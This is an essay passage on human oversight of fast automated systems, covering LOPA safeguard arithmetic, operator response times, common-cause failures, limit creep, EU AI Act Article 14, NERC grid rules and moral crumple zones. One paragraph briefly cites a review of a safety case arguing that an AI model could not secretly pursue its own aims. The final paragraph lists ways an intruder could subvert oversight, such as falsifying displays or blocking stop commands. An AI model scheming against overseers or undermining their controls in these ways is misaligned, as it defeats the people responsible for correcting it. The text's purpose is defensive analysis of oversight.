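*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through the example of a petrol tank like the one that overflowed and exploded at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, in 2005. Ships fill the tank 50 times a year, and staff connect the wrong tank once in every 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year. Three safeguards can prevent an overflow: an operator responds to a high-level alarm, a second operator checks the level by other means, and an automatic system shuts off the flow. If each fails one time in ten, this mistake causes an overflow 0.25 × 0.1³ = 0.00025 times a year, or once in 4,000 years. Chambers chose figures typical of companies' submissions to HSE and doesn't endorse them for real plants.

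An operator's response usually earns the one-in-ten credit described earlier. HSE says one in 100 may be achievable at best, if a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work. After Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009), made up of British industry and government specialists, wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The document allows the usual credit only if the operator can complete the whole response before the point of no return. It advises caution about giving any credit to an operator who may have to consult a supervisor first.

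*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) gives a consultant's rules for how much time an operator needs to respond. The time allowed for the response should be no more than half the time the harm takes to develop. It should also be more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant. A human response therefore counts as a safeguard only against harm that takes more than 10 minutes to develop in the first case, or more than 20 in the second. Bridges also suggests that each operator may need to practise the response to each alarm once a year, because in a real event there is often no time to look up the procedure.

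The analyst in the isolation example would fail this test. If the company can accept at most four compromised computers, an intrusion that doubles every five minutes reaches that limit in ten minutes. The analyst would have to finish within five minutes, but the queue takes 20.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. In Chambers's example, the high-level alarm uses the same gauge that staff rely on to fill the tank. If the gauge sticks, it causes the overfilling and also silences the alarm, so Chambers leaves the alarm out of the calculation in that case. The gauge fails dangerously about 0.0137 times a year while the tank is filling, and the two remaining layers reduce this to one overflow in about 7,300 years. Including the alarm would change the result to one in 73,000 years.

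Human errors can also share a cause. The Process Safety Leadership Group says the simplest safe assumption is that an operator whose mistake started the trouble will also fail to respond to the alarm. The fatigue or misunderstanding behind the first error probably remains. A second person doesn't always catch the error. A checker who asks a colleague which valve to inspect may correctly confirm that the wrong valve is closed.

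For two layers, Ghanem uses a formula that includes the shared causes:

probability that both fail = p₁ · p₂ + Cov

The covariance, Cov, is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together. Suppose every layer fails 10% of the time, and a single cause, such as a power cut, disables all of them 2% of the time.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
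|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With two layers, the covariance is about 0.017, which is more than the product of the two failure rates. However many layers the company adds, they will still all fail together at least 2% of the time. Removing the shared cause would help far more than adding a fourth layer. In the laptop software, a size limit and a monitor count as two layers only if they don't depend on the same server or settings file.

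### Objections to deciding in advance

Nobody can list every emergency beforehand, but people can set limits that restrict what a machine does regardless of the cause. Software allowed to isolate at most 80 laptops stops at 80 whether the cause is a faulty update, an attacker's trick or something nobody has thought of. Knight Capital's account limit would have worked the same way if the firm had connected it to the order system.

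That answer covers machines that do too much, but not new kinds of event that call for a fast action nobody has authorised. A person then has to improvise. General preparation can make this quicker, though even a well-prepared operator will sometimes be too slow. Like Bainbridge, Bridges prefers general guidance to set responses, and recommends short troubleshooting guides that cover what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find the cause and how to work around it.

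Limits also tend to widen over time. Approval queues annoy people, nothing has gone wrong lately, and a small increase seems harmless. If a manager raises the limit by 20% every three months, 80 laptops become more than 700 within three years. A quiet period is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the software has made 1,000 isolations without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none:

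(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

Ghanem's remedy is to record every widening with the approver's name, and to choose an approver from outside the team that builds or runs the software. Raised limits could also expire. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It recommends that such an argument have a justified period of validity and specify what behaviour would invalidate it. A company could likewise let a raised limit lapse after six months, or after the first serious mistake. Expiry is a stronger safeguard than a record because the limit tightens if nobody does anything, though a determined manager could still renew it.

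Several systems can each stay within safe limits and still cause harm together, as trading firms did when they all paused during the Flash Crash. The same can happen inside one company. For example, one program might isolate a login server while another suspends the administrators' accounts. Staff could reverse either action alone, but after both, nobody can log in to reverse anything. The company can prevent this by listing what each reversal depends on, protecting those things from automatic action and setting a combined limit for all its programs.

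LOPA is not much help in finding such combinations. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) warned that the method suits complex systems poorly because their failures often depend on each other. Testing the programs together is better, but a company can test only its own. A body with authority over all the companies, such as an exchange or a grid operator, has to set common limits. In cyber defence nobody has that authority over every network, so the objection remains largely unanswered there.

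Some actions have no safe default. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting off a plant's power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep running. If a controller for emergency cooling loses contact with its supervisors, the worst response is to stop the cooling. Engineers can sometimes create a safe default by adding a simpler backup controller with its own power supply. A hospital that may have to disconnect its patient records can keep a separate read-only copy, so that disconnection does less harm.

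If no such fallback is possible, a strict rule of reversibility would forbid the machine from acting without approval. That is reasonable for a counterattack, which can wait, but would be wrong for automatic load shedding on a power grid, which has to happen within seconds. Reconnecting customers restores their electricity but doesn't undo the harm of a night without heating. Engineers authorise load shedding anyway, because a complete blackout would harm more people for longer. Ghanem accepts that physical systems, where reversal is often impossible, need separate treatment. For these systems, the accountable person has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from doing nothing, and decide before the emergency which to risk.

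## Legal duties of oversight and the assignment of blame

The law can hold several parties responsible for how an automated system is overseen. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight, and companies that use them to appoint the overseers. North American grid rules give authority to trained operators, and financial rules hold the trading firm responsible.

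### What Article 14 requires

The Act's main rule on oversight is Article 14. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider (usually the company that makes the system) has to enable them to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
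- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The provider has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so the overseer can be on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

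Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act because it only required companies using a system to follow the provider's instructions, which left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The final Act partly fixes this by requiring these companies, under Article 26, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. It also says overseers should "properly" understand a system, whereas the draft said "fully", which was probably impossible for a large neural network.

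The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača in which warnings about an algorithm's accuracy had only limited effects. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can when making each decision.

### Whether a fast system can comply

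Article 14 sets no time limit for intervention. Suppose an AI controller protects a large city's grid by disconnecting districts of 1,000 homes when it predicts an overload, and a fault makes it disconnect a district needlessly every half-second. If an operator takes two minutes to notice the fault, diagnose it and press the stop button, 240,000 homes lose power. If the controller has to wait for approval after three districts, the operator has time to press the same button with only 3,000 homes disconnected.

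Even the second controller breaks the law if the law is read strictly, because nobody can stop the first three disconnections. A more lenient reading would allow it, since the operator can prevent the fourth and reverse the others. The lenient reading fits the text better, because Article 14 calls for risks to be prevented or minimised and lets providers build oversight measures into the system before they sell it.

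But built-in limits can't completely replace the overseer, since people must be able to oversee the system while it runs. The lenient reading is also hard to defend if the system's first action does irreversible harm, such as cutting off someone's breathing equipment. A stop button can't prevent that harm, so safety depends on the Act's other requirements, including those on risk management and accuracy.

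The stop button must also leave the system in a safe state. Switching this controller off during an overload could make matters worse, so conventional relays would have to take over. The duties don't apply yet, so courts haven't had to choose between the two readings.

### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for this category until June 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that to qualify, the AI must directly protect the physical infrastructure and its user must be an organisation officially designated as a critical entity.

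The draft treats AI that looks for anomalies in a grid's stability or load distribution as high-risk, but excludes AI that forecasts demand, provided that separate systems handle safety. This leaves out some important decisions. For example, a forecasting tool that helped to schedule power stations the day before Spain's 2025 blackout would probably not have counted as high-risk.

AI used only for cybersecurity is also excluded, so Article 14 wouldn't cover containment software under this heading, even though it could isolate a grid control room by mistake. Trading programs aren't on the list either, and a conventional relay with a fixed setting isn't AI. Article 14 therefore applies to only a small group of the fast systems in these three sectors, all of them on the grid.

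These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

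Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus exempts a whole model, not just the units already sold, so a supplier that sells one grid controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones to private companies without meeting the new requirements. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026*.

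### Rules for grids and markets

NERC's reliability standards require people who run the high-voltage grid in real time to hold a NERC certificate. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act, or order others to act, to keep its area reliable. Recipients must obey an order unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. EOP-011 requires plans for manual load shedding that can take effect quickly enough for the emergency.

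For faster events, NERC requires planners to design automatic load shedding and to reassess the design at least every five years. Operators do not have to supervise each disconnection.

| Rules | Who has the duty | What they must do | What happens when people are too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider, with duties for the company using the system | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | Built-in measures can help, but people must still be able to oversee the system |
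| NERC standards | The grid company, through its certified operators | Keep the grid reliable, if necessary by shedding load | Automatic load shedding acts as planned |
| Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 | The broker or trading firm | Keep effective limits on its orders | The limits block orders automatically |

The grid and market rules suit fast systems better because they specify what must work when nobody can intervene. Article 14 covers many kinds of AI, from recruitment software to grid controllers, so it could hardly be as specific. NERC and financial regulators also usually penalise companies, which makes it harder for a company to shift the blame to whoever was on duty. After the 2012 trading failure, for example, the SEC penalised Knight Capital, not the technician who missed a server.

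### Adding a person to fix a machine

Crootof and colleagues call one common mistake in such laws the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have used since the 1950s to divide up work. A lawmaker might add a person to an inflexible algorithm because people are flexible, without considering how the two affect each other. A person who can't keep up with the machine has no chance to use that flexibility.

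Adding a person to an automated process may achieve little, as Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud shows. The system accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. If the cases were comparable, human review more than halved the error rate but still left nearly half of the accusations wrong. After a lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

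Ben Green examined more than 40 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and thinks such requirements can do harm. In a 2022 paper, he argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that the policies require, and that the policies then make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. The evidence for his first claim is strong, since it includes much of the research on automation bias. The second is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have rejected without the promise of oversight. But the Michigan case shows the danger, because a process with a 44% error rate would have satisfied a rule that required only a human reviewer.

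Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. For a fast system, that evidence could be a comparison of how long a person takes to intervene with how long harm takes to occur. The operator of the grid controller would fail such a test without the three-district limit.

### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who can't prevent an accident may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest operator.

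One of Elish's main cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators didn't realise that a valve had stuck open. They made the accident worse by cutting back the flow of emergency cooling water, and many people blamed them. But their instruments indicated that the valve was closed, and no instrument showed directly whether water covered the reactor core.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

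Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case in the US Navy. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had been using it in manual mode. He didn't know that this mode removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations by accident. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

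In all three cases people had minutes or longer to act, so there was room to argue about what they should have done. An operator who has half a second can't reasonably be blamed for failing to intervene. Crootof and colleagues warn that the draft AI Act might make such blame more likely, because it focused on giving the overseer more abilities. A company could point to the stop button and blame the overseer for not pressing it.

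A named person can still be useful even if they have no time to intervene. Somebody has to explain the event to those it harmed, preserve the records and make sure the company corrects the fault. A manager who knows this will be their job may also refuse to switch on a system they don't understand. That benefit isn't certain, since telling airline pilots they would have to account for their performance didn't significantly change how they performed.

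The argument is strongest for the person who sets the machine's pre-authorised limits. Crootof and colleagues say that holding a person responsible can be legitimate if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The manager who approved the three-district limit may have had all four for weeks, while the operator on duty had none of them during the first second and a half. The operator can explain what happened without being held responsible for it.

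### What an overseer needs

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system and the effects of intervening. Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions, which tiredness or a threat can prevent. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which bad working conditions can undermine.

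The table applies these conditions to the grid controller, which can disconnect three districts within a second and a half.

| Condition | Operator on duty | Engineer who sets the limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | None over the first three districts, but can refuse a fourth and reconnect the others | Can lower the limit, exclude hospitals or refuse to switch the controller on |
| Epistemic access | Learns of the disconnections after they happen | Can study tests and simulations, but can't foresee every fault |
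| Self-control | May be tired or startled | Has time to think, but may face pressure from managers |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to keep the power on, but may fear blame for stopping the controller | Wants a safe system, but may have a deadline to meet |

Even a skilled and well-motivated operator fails the test for the first three districts, because nobody can influence a disconnection that has already happened. The engineer comes closer to meeting all four conditions but doesn't know what will go wrong. The company needs both people, and should judge the operator only on what happens after the third disconnection.

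Ditz and colleagues, some of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, add that an attacker can target the oversight itself. An intruder could, for example, falsify the readings on the operator's screen, block the stop command, or bribe or threaten the operator. An intruder who can change the three-district limit doesn't need to do any of this, so the company has to protect the settings at least as carefully as the stop button.
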